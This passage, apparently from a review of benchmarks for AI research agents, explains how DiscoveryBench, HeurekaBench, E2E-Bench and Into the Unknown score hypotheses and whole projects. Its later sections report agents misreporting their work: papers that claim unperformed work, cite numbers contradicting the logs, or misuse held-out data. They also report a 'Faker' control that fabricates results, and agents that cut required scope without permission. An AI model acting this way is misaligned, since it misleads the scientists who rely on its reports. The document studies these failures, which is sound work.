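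In early runs, some agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of running new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't consider this irrational, since old records are useful evidence. But it meant the runs were no longer independent, so they now isolate each one.

### Telling a discovery from a lucky reading

In ARIA's second benchmark, the agent must find the best mixture of 40 ingredients. The measurements contain random errors, but the final score depends on the mixture's true quality, minus a penalty for each experiment after the first 15. The agent therefore has to treat a high reading as a hypothesis. If it measures 100 equally good mixtures once each, the best reading will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. Repeating the measurement would expose the error but require another experiment.

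Rowstron and Chadha ran each model 50 times in four versions of Albert. The basic version gave the model only the instruments, and the others added the ability to write code, a memory of strategies from earlier runs, or both. Surprisingly, simply having these additions helped little. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but ran about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's programs were also too large to finish in the time available.

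This partly supports Corral's finding that changing the scaffold doesn't reliably help. But Rowstron and Chadha conclude instead that the model, tools, memory and cost limits all interact. GPT-OSS's results in Corral fit that view better than they fit a fixed 1.5% share for the scaffold.

### More recent tests

Corral's three models all date from 2024 or 2025, and several newer benchmarks test the same abilities. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built DiscoverPhysics, which has 22 simulated worlds with altered laws of motion. Some worlds contain invisible particles that affect the visible ones. DiG-bench has 70 games and hides the objective of each as well as its rules. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, interprets the DiG-bench results in the newsletter *Import AI 469* as a sign of some creative intuition in Claude Fable.

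The results from CausalGame are less favourable. The agent designs drones, sends them into simulated battles and tries to find out why some survive. According to MBZUAI's *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), leading models ran batches of experiments, analysed the results and improved their designs, but they rarely worked out what determined survival, and they usually lost the game.

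Revision also remains a problem in longer projects. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, partly because they were poor at backtracking when an approach failed. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra repeated nearly all the same kinds of failure. Two projects are too few to show how common these failures are, but the papers' original researchers assessed the work themselves, so the evidence doesn't depend on missing links in a graph.

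## DiscoveryBench and E2E-Bench: scoring written hypotheses and whole projects

Most of the benchmarks so far end in something a program can check, such as a number, a gene or a list of ions. But researchers usually state a finding in a sentence, and a whole project also produces code, data files and a report. None of these has a single correct form. DiscoveryBench, a 2024 benchmark presented at ICLR 2025, compares an agent's written hypothesis with one already established from the same data. E2E-Bench, part of the AstaBench suite, has no known result to compare with, so its graders check whether the agent carried out the steps the project required.

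### A hypothesis in three parts

*DiscoveryBench* defines a hypothesis as a statement about the world that a given dataset either supports or does not. Each hypothesis has three parts:

- Context: the conditions that limit the claim, such as "for men over the age of 30". If the claim states none, the context is the full dataset.
- Variables: the quantities or categories involved, such as age and income. One is the target, and the others help to explain it.
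- Relationship: how the variables interact, for example "inversely proportional".

To make a task, the builders hide one part of a reference hypothesis and ask the agent to find it. One such hypothesis is that socioeconomic status has a larger effect on completing a college degree for women (0.4995) than for men (0.4467). Here the builders hide the relationship, and the agent must work out from the data how the effect differs between the sexes.

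DiscoveryBench has 264 tasks based on more than 20 papers in sociology, biology, the humanities, economics, engineering and meta-science (the study of research itself). Of the 239 tasks in the test set, 110 require more than one dataset. Some hypotheses appear in an easy and a hard version. For instance, the easy version might include people's body mass index (BMI), while the hard version includes only their height and weight.

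The builders reproduced each finding before using it, which took up to 90 hours of work per dataset and failed about 30% of the time. As in MoSciBench, the reference answers are therefore known to be reachable from the files. The builders also looked through 785 records in Zenodo, a public research archive, and found three usable code repositories. They included some hypotheses that the data supported but the papers did not report, so a model can't have memorised those from the papers.

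### Computing the matching score

Two correct answers may have hardly any words in common, so an LLM judge, GPT-4, compares them. It splits both the agent's hypothesis and the reference into separate claims and identifies the three parts of each. It then pairs up claims whose contexts it considers equivalent, and compares the variables and relationship within each pair. The hypothesis matching score (HMS), which runs from 0 to 100, is

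HMS(hᵖ, hᵍ) = ctx_F1(hᵖ, hᵍ) × (1/|M|) × Σᵢ [var_F1(hᵢᵖ, hᵢᵍ) × rel_acc(hᵢᵖ, hᵢᵍ)],

where hᵖ is the agent's hypothesis, hᵍ is the reference, M is the set of paired claims, and the sum runs over all |M| pairs. The terms ctx_F1 and var_F1 are F1 scores for the contexts and the variables, calculated as in BixBench3. The term rel_acc is 100 if the relationship is the same, 50 if it is broader than the reference but includes it, and 0 otherwise.

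Take the hypothesis about college degrees, and suppose the judge treats it as one claim about everyone in the data, with three variables: socioeconomic status, sex and degree completion. Here are two invented answers:

- Answer A: "People of higher socioeconomic status are more likely to complete a degree." This is true but leaves out the difference between the sexes.
- Answer B: "Among women, degree completion rises with socioeconomic status, with an effect of 0.4995. Among men, the effect is 0.4467." This contains everything in the reference.

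Answer A has the right context and two of the three variables, so var_F1 is 4/5, or 0.8. Its relationship is broader than the reference, which earns 50. The score for answer B depends on how the judge splits the sentences:

| Answer and reading | Context | Variables | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 |
| B, if neither "women" nor "men" matches "everyone" | 0 | – | – | 0 |
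| B, if the judge accepts one of its two contexts | 0.67 | 0.8 | 50 | 27 |
| B, if the judge also splits the reference by sex | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

(The formula has no value when no contexts match, because it divides by the number of pairs. Zero is the natural reading.)

In two of the three readings, the complete answer scores lower than the incomplete one. The judge splits the agent's hypothesis and the reference independently, so it may split them differently. One could measure this problem by scoring several rewordings of each reference hypothesis, which should all get 100.

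The formula also penalises extra findings. If an agent states a one-claim reference hypothesis perfectly but adds two true claims about other groups, ctx_F1 falls to 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5, which lowers the score to 50.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The best score at release was 24.5, which the paper rounds to 25%. GPT-4o achieved it using a version of Reflexion that gave the agent its matching score after each attempt and allowed up to three attempts. A scientist with a new dataset would not have this feedback. Without it, the best score was 16.3, from a version of GPT-4 that wrote all its code in one go.

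Even 16.3 may overstate how much agents learned from the data. Llama 3 scored 11.5 when it was given only the question and a description of the dataset, compared with 12.1 when it wrote code to analyse the data and 13.5 as a ReAct agent. Most of its score could therefore have come from memory or plausible guesses. GPT-4o scored zero without the data because it declined to guess.

Agents did better at finding relationships than at finding the context or the variables, probably because the last two require a wider search. Scores fell as the reference analysis grew longer. According to the paper's text, extra domain knowledge helped one agent on archaeology tasks, but the labels show that agent scoring 9.9 with the knowledge and 17.5 without it. If the labels are right, the result agrees with MoSciBench, where domain knowledge slightly lowered accuracy.

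*ASTABENCH* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same 239 tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 33.7, in a simple ReAct scaffold that cost about four cents per task. GPT-5 scored 30.5, which is within the margin of error. An agent designed for data analysis did no better, at 31.1. GPT-4o scored 13.2 in ReAct, close to its 15.4 at release, so the two sets of scores seem roughly comparable. On that basis, the best score without feedback from the grader doubled in about a year.

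*Agentics 2.0* (Gliozzo, Lee and Defosse, March 2026) reports state-of-the-art performance for a workflow that first collects evidence from each table and from a ReAct agent, then combines it into one hypothesis. The evaluation used 186 problems, leaving out one of the ten problem sets and two other problems, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the score of 33.7.

### True hypotheses that don't match

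Each question in DiscoveryBench is meant to lead to only one answer, but this is hard to guarantee with real data. One task is to find out whether a stronger "time preference" leads to a higher BMI. Time preference is how much a person favours having something now over having it later. The survey data offer several ways to measure it, including whether people had recently added to their savings or drawn on them, and by how much. Two careful analysts could choose different measures and reach different conclusions, as the teams in Silberzahn and colleagues' study did.

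An agent might find that the link exists but disappears after adjusting for family income. That could be more useful than the original finding, but the judge would probably give it 0 for the relationship. An agent that reports a real pattern in a different group of people also scores 0 if no context matches. The score therefore measures whether an agent recovers one particular finding. This is a reasonable test of competence, since a good analyst should usually find a well-supported result when asked about it, but a poor test of originality, because a new discovery and a mistake can get the same score.

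### HeurekaBench: open questions from papers and code

*HeurekaBench* (January 2026) allows broader answers. Its first version covers single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells. A typical question might be how the activity of cytokines, the immune system's signalling proteins, changes in ageing muscle. The agent must decide which analyses would answer it.

The builders started with 22 papers from *Nature* and *Cell* that had public data and code. They created the questions in four steps:

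1. One language model extracted ten candidate findings from each paper, with the passages that supported them.
2. Other models described the paper's code, matched it to the findings and assembled a workflow for each.
3. People ran the workflows, made small repairs, and kept a finding only if the output agreed with the paper.
4. A model turned the surviving findings into questions and answers. The builders then removed questions that models could answer from memory, and people checked the rest.

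Of about 220 candidates, 41 findings from 13 papers passed the check. The builders turned these into 50 open-ended and 50 multiple-choice questions. A finding that failed may still be correct, because the assembled code may have been at fault. The builders also wrote 12 questions from findings they couldn't reproduce because the model had invented the use of a specialised tool or its output. The reference answers to those 12 depend on the papers alone.

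GPT-4o grades an open-ended answer by breaking both the answer and the reference into single facts, such as a condition, a trend or a conclusion. It then checks which reference facts are present, partly present or missing, and rates the answer from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 only if it includes every reference fact and contradicts none of them.

Unlike DiscoveryBench, HeurekaBench doesn't penalise extra findings that are consistent with the reference. This is fairer to an agent that discovers something the paper's researchers missed. But, as in ARIA's virtual worlds, an agent can add unsupported claims without lowering its rating, as long as they don't conflict with the reference. An agent that reports only a true finding that differs from the reference still gets a low rating.

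### E2E-Bench: from instructions to a finished report

DiscoveryBench and HeurekaBench give the agent existing data and grade only its conclusion. In E2E-Bench, the agent runs a computational experiment from start to finish. The projects all concern AI, mainly language processing, so the agent can do everything in software.

One project is about recognising emotions in conversations. An existing model, DAG-ERC, links each remark to some of the earlier ones by fixed rules. The agent must test whether adding links between remarks with similar content makes the model more accurate. The instructions specify the dataset, the similarity measure, the threshold for adding a link, two comparison models, and a pilot study of 20 conversations. The agent returns a report, its code, a log of its work, and any other artifacts, such as results files.

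These detailed instructions already include much of the planning, and Bragg and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark tests planning and idea generation only weakly. FIRE-Bench instead leaves the experimental design to the agent.

To create the projects, the builders collected 288 highly cited papers on language processing. A program repeatedly picked two at random and had a language model propose research ideas that combined them. Software then simplified, filtered and ranked the roughly 400 resulting ideas. People reviewed the best ones, discarding those that were impossible and fixing others, until they had 50 projects, 40 of them for testing.

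The program that proposed the ideas belongs to CodeScientist, one of the agents tested, which might have given that agent an advantage. The harder version, E2E-Bench-Hard, uses a different program, HypER. CodeScientist scored almost the same on both versions, so any advantage was probably small.

HypER starts with a highly cited paper, identifies a research trend that follows from it, proposes an idea, and refines that idea using related papers. People again reviewed the ideas but did not simplify them. The resulting projects tend to need more comparisons, measurements and statistical tests. One example combines two ways of prompting a language model and compares four conditions using paired t-tests, effect sizes and confidence intervals.

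Even this project is only a pilot, because the agent is not allowed to run the full experiment without a person's approval. The larger of its two pilot stages evaluates 50 questions. If a method gets about half of them right, its accuracy has a standard error of seven percentage points, so the study could easily miss a real improvement, and an agent could complete every step without finding out whether the hypothesis is true.

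### How the rubric works

A language model writes a rubric for each project when it generates the idea, and people check and correct the rubric. The criteria cover steps such as loading the right dataset, building a baseline or running a significance test. An LLM judge checks the report, the code and the other artifacts separately for evidence on each criterion. The agent gets credit only if at least one of the three shows that it met the criterion and none shows that it did not. A project's score is the share of criteria met.

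Checking the code and artifacts as well as the report makes a considerable difference. In Bragg and colleagues' analysis, the agent appeared from the report to have met 60% of the criteria, but the code or artifacts contradicted the report on 16% of all criteria, just over a quarter of the apparent successes. The code also contained some work that the reports had left out. A person checked 50 of the judge's decisions and found 92% of them correct.

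### Most steps done, few projects finished

The table shows the average share of criteria met and the share of projects in which the agent met all of them, where Bragg and colleagues report it:

| Agent and model | E2E-Bench | E2E-Bench-Hard | Fully complete (standard / hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda, Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.5% | 68.2% | 0% / 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3% | 64.5% | 5% / 3% |
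| Smolagents Coder, GPT-5 | 62.8% | 30.3% | – |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5% | 38.9% | – |
| ReAct, GPT-5 | 30.0% | 42.1% | – |
| Faker, GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 25.4% | 0% / 0% |

Each test set has 40 projects, so 3% is a single project. An agent that meets about 70% of the criteria therefore almost never meets all of them, which is roughly what multiplying the success rates would predict.

Faker is a control that does no research. For about three cents, it prompts a language model to invent a report, code and results that look like those of a successful project. It still scored 39% on the standard version, above GPT-5's 30% in ReAct. A score of 40% could therefore come from an agent that did a fair amount of real work or from one that did none.

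GPT-5's results probably varied widely between projects, so its low average score of 30% may not describe a typical run. Its margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 38 points, which is roughly what would result if it met 80% of the criteria in three-eighths of the projects and none in the rest. If so, its main problem may have been failing to deliver anything usable.

The share of complete projects is a stricter measure, and Faker scores zero on it. But it can be too strict, because a project that lacks one secondary metric counts the same as one with no experiment. A better measure might be how often agents meet all of a few essential criteria chosen for each project, such as running the main comparison.

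### Qiushi Engine's result

Qiushi Engine, a research agent from Zhejiang University, had the highest score on E2E-Bench-Hard in early September 2026. Its developers report in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* that version 0.8, running on a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 81.6%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. It met 416 of 507 criteria and completed 4 of the 40 projects in full. Projects took an average of 9.7 hours and 34 million tokens, and the leaderboard lists a cost of $15.21 per project.

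The next-best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in a customised ReAct scaffold, scored 65.5% at $11.45 per project. GPT-5.5 in a similar scaffold scored 38.8%, but cost only $1.97. These results don't show how much of Qiushi Engine's lead comes from its scaffold, because the developers have not yet run controlled comparisons with different models.

The developers also compare their 10% completion rate with the earlier best of about 3%, which is four completed projects against one. Two equally good agents would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 36% of the time, so the higher average is much better evidence of progress than the completion rate.

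Comparisons with the 2025 paper need care. The leaderboard lists Asta Panda at 56.5%, although Bragg and colleagues reported 68.2%, and CodeScientist's score is also lower there. A stricter judge may be the reason. Faker's 25.4% comes from the original paper, so its score could also be lower under the current grading.

Qiushi Engine usually built the method, prepared the data and ran the main experiment. The developers classified what was missing, and some projects fall into several categories:

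- Repeated runs or statistical tests were missing in 16 projects.
- A core part of the method was missing in 11.
- A required measurement was missing in 10.
- Tests of what each component contributes were missing in 8.

The first category is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use the results, because without repeated runs, a small improvement could be due to the random settings used in training.

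Some failures had little to do with the quality of the research. One project required GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which the agent couldn't access, so it failed six of its 13 criteria. Using more tokens didn't seem to help, since token use had almost no correlation with the score.

### Full marks for a model that barely worked

A rubric written before the work begins has some of the advantages of preregistering a study. An agent can't change the standard to suit its results, and the same criteria apply to every system. But the person or model writing the rubric doesn't know what the experiment will find, so it is much easier to write criteria for whether the agent ran a test than for whether its conclusion makes sense.

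One of Qiushi Engine's four perfect scores shows the difference. The project was to improve emotion recognition in dialogue by adding common-sense knowledge. The new model's F1 score (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.000 to 0.066 across random seeds. The agent reported this instability as a genuine finding and met all 12 criteria. A negative finding can be good science, and the agent was right to report the poor result, but with scores that close to zero, many reviewers would suspect a bug in the model or the evaluation before drawing any conclusion about common-sense knowledge.

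The lowest-scoring project was meant to improve text classification, but the judge found no adequate measurement of accuracy. The agent still scored 50% because it had prepared both datasets, built the method and documented its prompts. Every criterion has the same weight, including those needed to get a result, so an agent can get this much credit without an answer.

A fixed rubric can also penalise an agent for correcting an error in its instructions. The instructions for another project described FactCC, a tool for checking summaries, as extracting facts from text. It actually classifies whether a summary is consistent with its source. According to the developers, the agent noticed the mistake and built the correct kind of tool, but the judge failed it on the relevant criterion, probably because the work didn't match the description.

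The developers also ran the evaluation themselves. They used their own web interface and tools, chose one of four operating modes for each project, and exported the results for grading. They say they didn't edit the outputs, and they scored them with AstaBench's official program rather than their own. However, the system is closed, so outsiders can't repeat the runs under the same conditions.

The developers suggest that a future version of the agent could use each project's rubric as a checklist while it works. On this benchmark, that would show the agent the grading criteria, so a higher score would no longer show that it could work out what a sound study needs. A checklist is still a sensible feature for a company that wants complete reports.

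A good rubric score is evidence that an agent can turn detailed instructions into working code and organised results, which is valuable in itself. To check whether the conclusions are sound, independent researchers could rerun the code from the four projects with perfect scores, using new random seeds, and decide without seeing the rubric whether they would rely on the findings.

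## Into the Unknown: papers on questions no one has answered

Qiushi Engine earned full marks on one E2E-Bench project for a model that barely worked, because the rubric checked the steps but set no standard for the result. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to set that standard. The scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, each supplied a paper from their own work, an unpublished idea for a follow-up, and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. The agent has to do the research and return a new paper with its code and logs.

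The 15 problems come mainly from quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. No one has carried out any of the follow-ups, so the problems have no reference answers. Even Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks also come from working scientists, uses only work that its contributors have already done.

### Why the scientist chooses the direction

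If an agent chooses its own topic, a grader must decide whether the question was worth asking and whether the agent answered it properly. Kim and colleagues point out that a weak paper from such a system could reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. In *Into the Unknown*, a specialist has already decided that the question is worth pursuing, so only the execution needs grading.

The specialist can also say in advance what a good answer must include without knowing the answer. For example, a physicist can require that a new method use half as many measurements as the old one, even if no such method exists yet.

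This arrangement doesn't test whether the agent can choose a question, which may be the hardest part of research to automate. The instructions also settle many smaller choices, including what the agent must keep fixed, what it may change, which older methods it must compare against and which files it must deliver. But the agent still has to invent something, which BixBench3 never requires.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study by Kirgis and colleagues mentioned earlier, experts instead graded the agents' papers only after the work was finished. They rejected both papers, according to Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond fabrication*. Experts who grade finished work can credit an approach that no one expected, but they may also shift their standard to suit the paper. Writing the conditions beforehand prevents this but risks penalising a good paper that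 took an unexpected route.

### Three conditions for a valid paper

Kim and colleagues turn the requirements into two rubrics, one on the honesty of the work and one specific to the research direction. A paper must meet three conditions:

- Integrity: the paper reports the work honestly. Its numbers match the logs, for example, and its code does what the text describes.
- Completeness: the agent has delivered everything the instructions require, such as a plan written before the tests began.
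- Sufficiency: the research meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Under strict grading, a paper meets a condition only if it passes every criterion for that condition. A more lenient version requires 90% of the criteria. Kim and colleagues call a paper that meets all three conditions under strict grading a valid submission, and the main metric is the share of papers that are valid submissions.

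GPT-6 Astra, which is also one of the agents tested, grades each paper four times. A paper passes a criterion if it gets the highest rating in at least three of the four gradings. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded a sample of 30 papers for integrity with a different judge, which passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

### From a direction to a rubric

One problem starts from a 2019 paper on automating X-ray experiments. Measuring a sample at every setting would take too long, so a program chooses where to measure next. It uses kriging, a statistical method that estimates the values between measured points and the uncertainty of each estimate. The paper gives two rules for choosing the next point, SMART and gSMART. The agent must develop a better rule and compare it with these two on five test functions whose true values are known.

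The scientist for each problem described the direction in two or three sentences and listed any special constraints. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into full instructions and rubrics, which the scientist then edited line by line. The scientists made 112 edits across the benchmark, some of which corrected serious problems. In the X-ray problem, the draft required an improvement on a "vast majority" of the five functions without giving a number. The draft also treated SMART and gSMART as part of the software package gpCAM, when the agent would have to build both rules on top of it.

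After the edits, the requirements led to criteria such as these:

| Requirement | What the judge checks | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The new rule is at least twice as efficient on four of the five functions | On each function, its error is clearly below that of both old rules at most measurement budgets | Direction |
| The comparison uses the real SMART and gSMART | The agent has built both rules to work with gpCAM | Direction |
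| The agent discloses any replacement of gpCAM's own components | The paper states and justifies each replacement | Integrity |
| Every method has the same three measures of accuracy and uncertainty | The agent has recalculated them for the old rules too | Direction |
| One procedure sets the parameters for all five functions | The paper's account of the tuning matches the logs | Integrity |

"Clearly below" means at least one standard deviation below. None of these criteria depends on knowing the new rule in advance. The efficiency requirement, which is part of the sufficiency condition, is the only one an agent can't meet through careful work alone, because meeting it takes an idea that works.

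Claude Opus 4.8 ran real experiments and developed a new rule, but its own analysis program labelled the result on one function a regression. The agent noted that it had not reached the twofold improvement on two or more functions. It then finished the paper, which it described as reporting "a real but modest advance".

### No valid papers in 135 attempts

Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They had no time limit, substantial computing power and up to five retries. The table gives the average share of criteria passed on each rubric, followed by the number of papers, out of 15, that met each condition under strict grading:

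| Model | Integrity criteria | Direction criteria | Honest | Complete | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.77% | 83.62% | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.38% | 80.00% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.73% | 74.89% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.50% | 71.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.50% | 66.83% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.26% | 60.15% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
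| Kimi K3 | 57.36% | 52.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.65% | 51.76% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.41% | 44.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the 135 papers was valid. Only 21 passed the integrity check, and one of those was also complete. There appear to be no published scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or for any Gemini model.

Integrity seems to be improving faster than the research itself. GPT-6 Astra had 11 honest papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 had four, while the older Claude models had none. Even by the 90% standard for sufficiency, GPT-6 Astra had only one more sufficient paper than Sol, four to three.

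### How high pass rates become zero

GPT-6 Astra passed almost 98% of the integrity criteria and 84% of the others without producing a valid paper. The reason is partly arithmetic. If the criteria are independent, the chance of passing all of them shrinks in the same way as the chance of completing an investigation with many steps:

| Chance of passing each criterion | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 40 criteria |
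|---|---|---|---|
| 97.77% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 83.62% | 17% | 3% | 0.08% |

If an agent wrote 15 papers, each graded on 20 criteria, and passed each criterion 83.62% of the time, there would be about a 65% chance that none of the papers met every criterion. With 40 criteria, it would need to pass each one 98.3% of the time to have an even chance of meeting them all in a single paper.

The arithmetic makes a score of zero unsurprising but doesn't fully explain it, because the criteria are neither independent nor equally hard. A somewhat more careful agent would soon produce valid papers if the failures were random slips, but not if each problem has one target that no agent can reach. The breakdown of failures suggests that such targets are common, since 83 of the 135 papers, including nine of GPT-6 Astra's 15, missed scientific targets that the scientist had set.

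The usual alternative is partial credit. PaperBench, an earlier benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers, has more than 8,300 separately graded outcomes for 20 papers, according to Scale AI. All-or-nothing grading would be useless there because, with an average of more than 400 outcomes per paper, even an agent that got each one right 99% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of a perfect replication.

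But an agent can earn partial credit without doing any research, as Faker showed in E2E-Bench. A scientist also can't use 84% of a paper if the missing part is the main result. The two kinds of score are most useful together, because the pass rates still separate GPT-6 Astra from GLM 5.3 when both score zero on the main metric.

### Papers that don't match the work

Kim and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven categories, and a paper can fall into several. Among the 114 papers that failed:

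- 90 did not match their own code.
- 85 reported numbers that contradicted the logs or other evidence.
- 68 claimed work that the agent had not done.
- 23 used held-out data, which should be kept for the final test, during development.
- 21 made misleading comparisons or drew misleading conclusions.
- 15 misreported the results of the older methods.
- 2 presented results written directly into the code as if the code had calculated them.

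The last category was rare, which suggests that agents seldom faked a result in the crudest way. More often, they did considerable work and then described it incorrectly. This can be harder to detect because the code runs and many of the numbers are real.

GPT-6 Astra did much better here. None of its papers contradicted the evidence or mismatched the code. One claimed work that the agent had not done, and one used held-out data. Those two flags explain at most two of its four failures. The judge's four gradings may have been tied on the others, in which case the strict rule might have failed an honest paper.

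On the other rubric, 128 papers lacked adequate files or records, 120 departed from the required method or protocol, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanation. The open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3) also failed the requirements for originality and use of the literature in 34 of 45 papers, compared with 29 of 90 for the other models.

### Accepting weak checks and giving up early

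To find out how the papers went wrong, Kim and colleagues examined 64 traces for three behaviours they had defined in advance. Claude Opus 5 proposed examples, and three of the researchers checked each one. They initially agreed on 156 of the 192 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

- Lenient self-verification, in 58 traces: the agent treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.
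- Insufficient backtracking, in 34: the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall instead of trying to fix it.
- Self-directed scope reduction, in 21: the agent replaced required work with something smaller or easier without permission.

Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but the program that launched the experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to confirm that every experiment had finished, and copied the list of experiments from the first. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete. Because both lists omitted the same four planned runs, the check could not detect that they were missing. The agent could have found them by comparing the results with the original plan.

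The high rate of lenient checking partly reflects mistakes that agents later corrected. In a study of colour perception, for instance, Claude Opus 5 declared its paper complete before adding some required confidence intervals, then noticed the omission and added them. The audit also left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two agents that passed the most criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest agent included, showed lenient checking in six of its 12 traces, compared with all 52 traces from the other models. Stronger models may therefore have this problem less often.

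Kirgis and colleagues also observed insufficient backtracking, which is harder to judge than a faulty check. Claude Opus 4.8 made several attempts at the X-ray problem before settling for a modest result. A human researcher might have stopped at the same point but, unlike the model, could have asked the scientist whether the target was realistic.

### Longer runs did not produce better papers

The slowest agents were among the weakest. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median run lasted 19.5 hours, compared with 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Kim and colleagues compared different agents on the same problem, Somers' D between run length and the share of direction criteria passed was −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, the agent with the longer run did worse in about two-thirds of these comparisons.

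This mostly reflects which agents are slow. Runs by the same agent on different problems showed no clear relationship (D = −0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.14).

Extra time may still help. Harder problems probably take longer and also get lower scores, which could hide any benefit. A better test would be to save each agent's paper at several points during a run and grade every version. If the three behaviours are the main obstacle, the score should level off once the agent starts treating its work as finished.

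### Is the bar too strict?

Because 128 papers had inadequate files or records, the benchmark looks like a test of paperwork. It requires a timestamped plan, a separate training log for each random seed and a record of failed attempts, among other items. A plan written beforehand makes it harder to change the question to suit the results, but many good human papers would not meet these requirements.

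Even without the completeness condition, no paper would be valid, because none met the sufficiency condition. Lowering the standard to 90% for all three conditions would allow at most eight valid papers out of 135, with up to four from GPT-6 Astra, three from Claude Opus 5.5 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The audit of the traces suggests that some requirements are too literal. The X-ray problem required running each method ten times with different random seeds. Claude Opus 4.8 ran one comparison method, measurement on a regular grid, only once, because a grid involves no randomness. Kim and colleagues accept that this explains the choice but still count it as an unauthorised reduction, though most scientists would probably agree with the agent.

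Strict grading can also override what a scientist wanted. In one chemistry problem, the agent must cut the number of calculations needed to train a model. The scientist edited the instructions to give full credit for a fivefold cut and partial credit for a twofold or threefold cut. But a criterion passes only if it gets the highest rating, so a threefold cut would probably count the same in the main metric as no improvement.

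No one has reached the targets, so some may be impossible. The scientists made several goals optional while editing, which suggests that the first drafts were too ambitious. A paper that carefully shows an idea doesn't work can be useful. Some of the problems allow for such a paper, but a target such as the twofold improvement in the X-ray problem does not.

Kim and colleagues do not report grading any human-written follow-ups, so no one knows how often a competent research group would produce a valid paper. The agents' result of zero out of 135 would show a large gap between agents and people if groups of specialists succeeded half the time, but it would reflect the rubrics more than the agents' ability if those groups almost never succeeded. An easier first step would be to grade the 15 original papers and their code for integrity, because the integrity criteria depend much less on the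 new research direction.

There is some evidence that the rubrics measure what the scientists care about. The scientists read three anonymous agent-written papers on their own problem and explained whether each had achieved its goal. The rubrics covered all 41 separate criticisms in their answers, and the automated judge agreed with every one. But this compares the judge only with the faults that experts found, so it doesn't show how often the judge fails work that an expert would accept, an error that would make the bar too strict.

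In another respect, the standard may be too low, because an agent could fix every fault the rubrics cover and still write a paper that the scientists would not consider good science. When they compared the quality and impact of the agents' papers with those of the originals, the scientists made 73 criticisms. The rubrics covered about three-quarters of these, and the judge agreed with 64% of the ones covered. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another found that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method, although the judge had given the paper top ratings for its use of the literature.

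## Who grades open-ended research: language models, experts and experiments

GPT-6 Astra graded all 135 papers in *Into the Unknown*, while the scientists who set the problems read only three papers each. Most benchmarks for open-ended research rely on an LLM judge because specialists' time is expensive and laboratory tests cost even more. But language models, experts and experiments miss different kinds of error, so a score depends partly on the grader.

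### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reanalysed all 540 of GPT-6 Astra's gradings, four for each paper, to see what caused the integrity failures. Papers failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code matched the text and 38% of those on whether the numbers were traceable, but only 1% of those on hard-coded results. Typically, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine.

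A number judged to lack support was not necessarily invented by the agent, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked by hand for the source of each of 256 numbers from 18 papers. After excluding 45 that were settings or extraction errors, they found that 158 of the remaining 211 came from the right result, 47 came from the wrong one, and 6 did not appear in the available files.

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were real values in the wrong place. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already traced. After correcting for this, the share is 81%, or about four in five. Some examples:

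| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | A standard deviation from a different run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the method it was meant to beat |
| An average over three random seeds | The result from one seed |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A time of 1.57 seconds in a log |

An agent may have invented each of the six missing numbers, calculated it without saving it, or quoted it from an earlier paper. Readers are misled in every case, but the distinction matters more to developers, because an agent that copied values into its paper automatically from labelled result files would avoid many of these mistakes.

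Two members of the research team did the labelling. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined, a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Kappa was 0.75 before one of them changed four labels after a check against the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier numbers blind, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The main finding may therefore be slightly understated, and the changed labels show that deciding whether a number belongs to a particular result takes some judgement.

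### Why searching for a number is not enough

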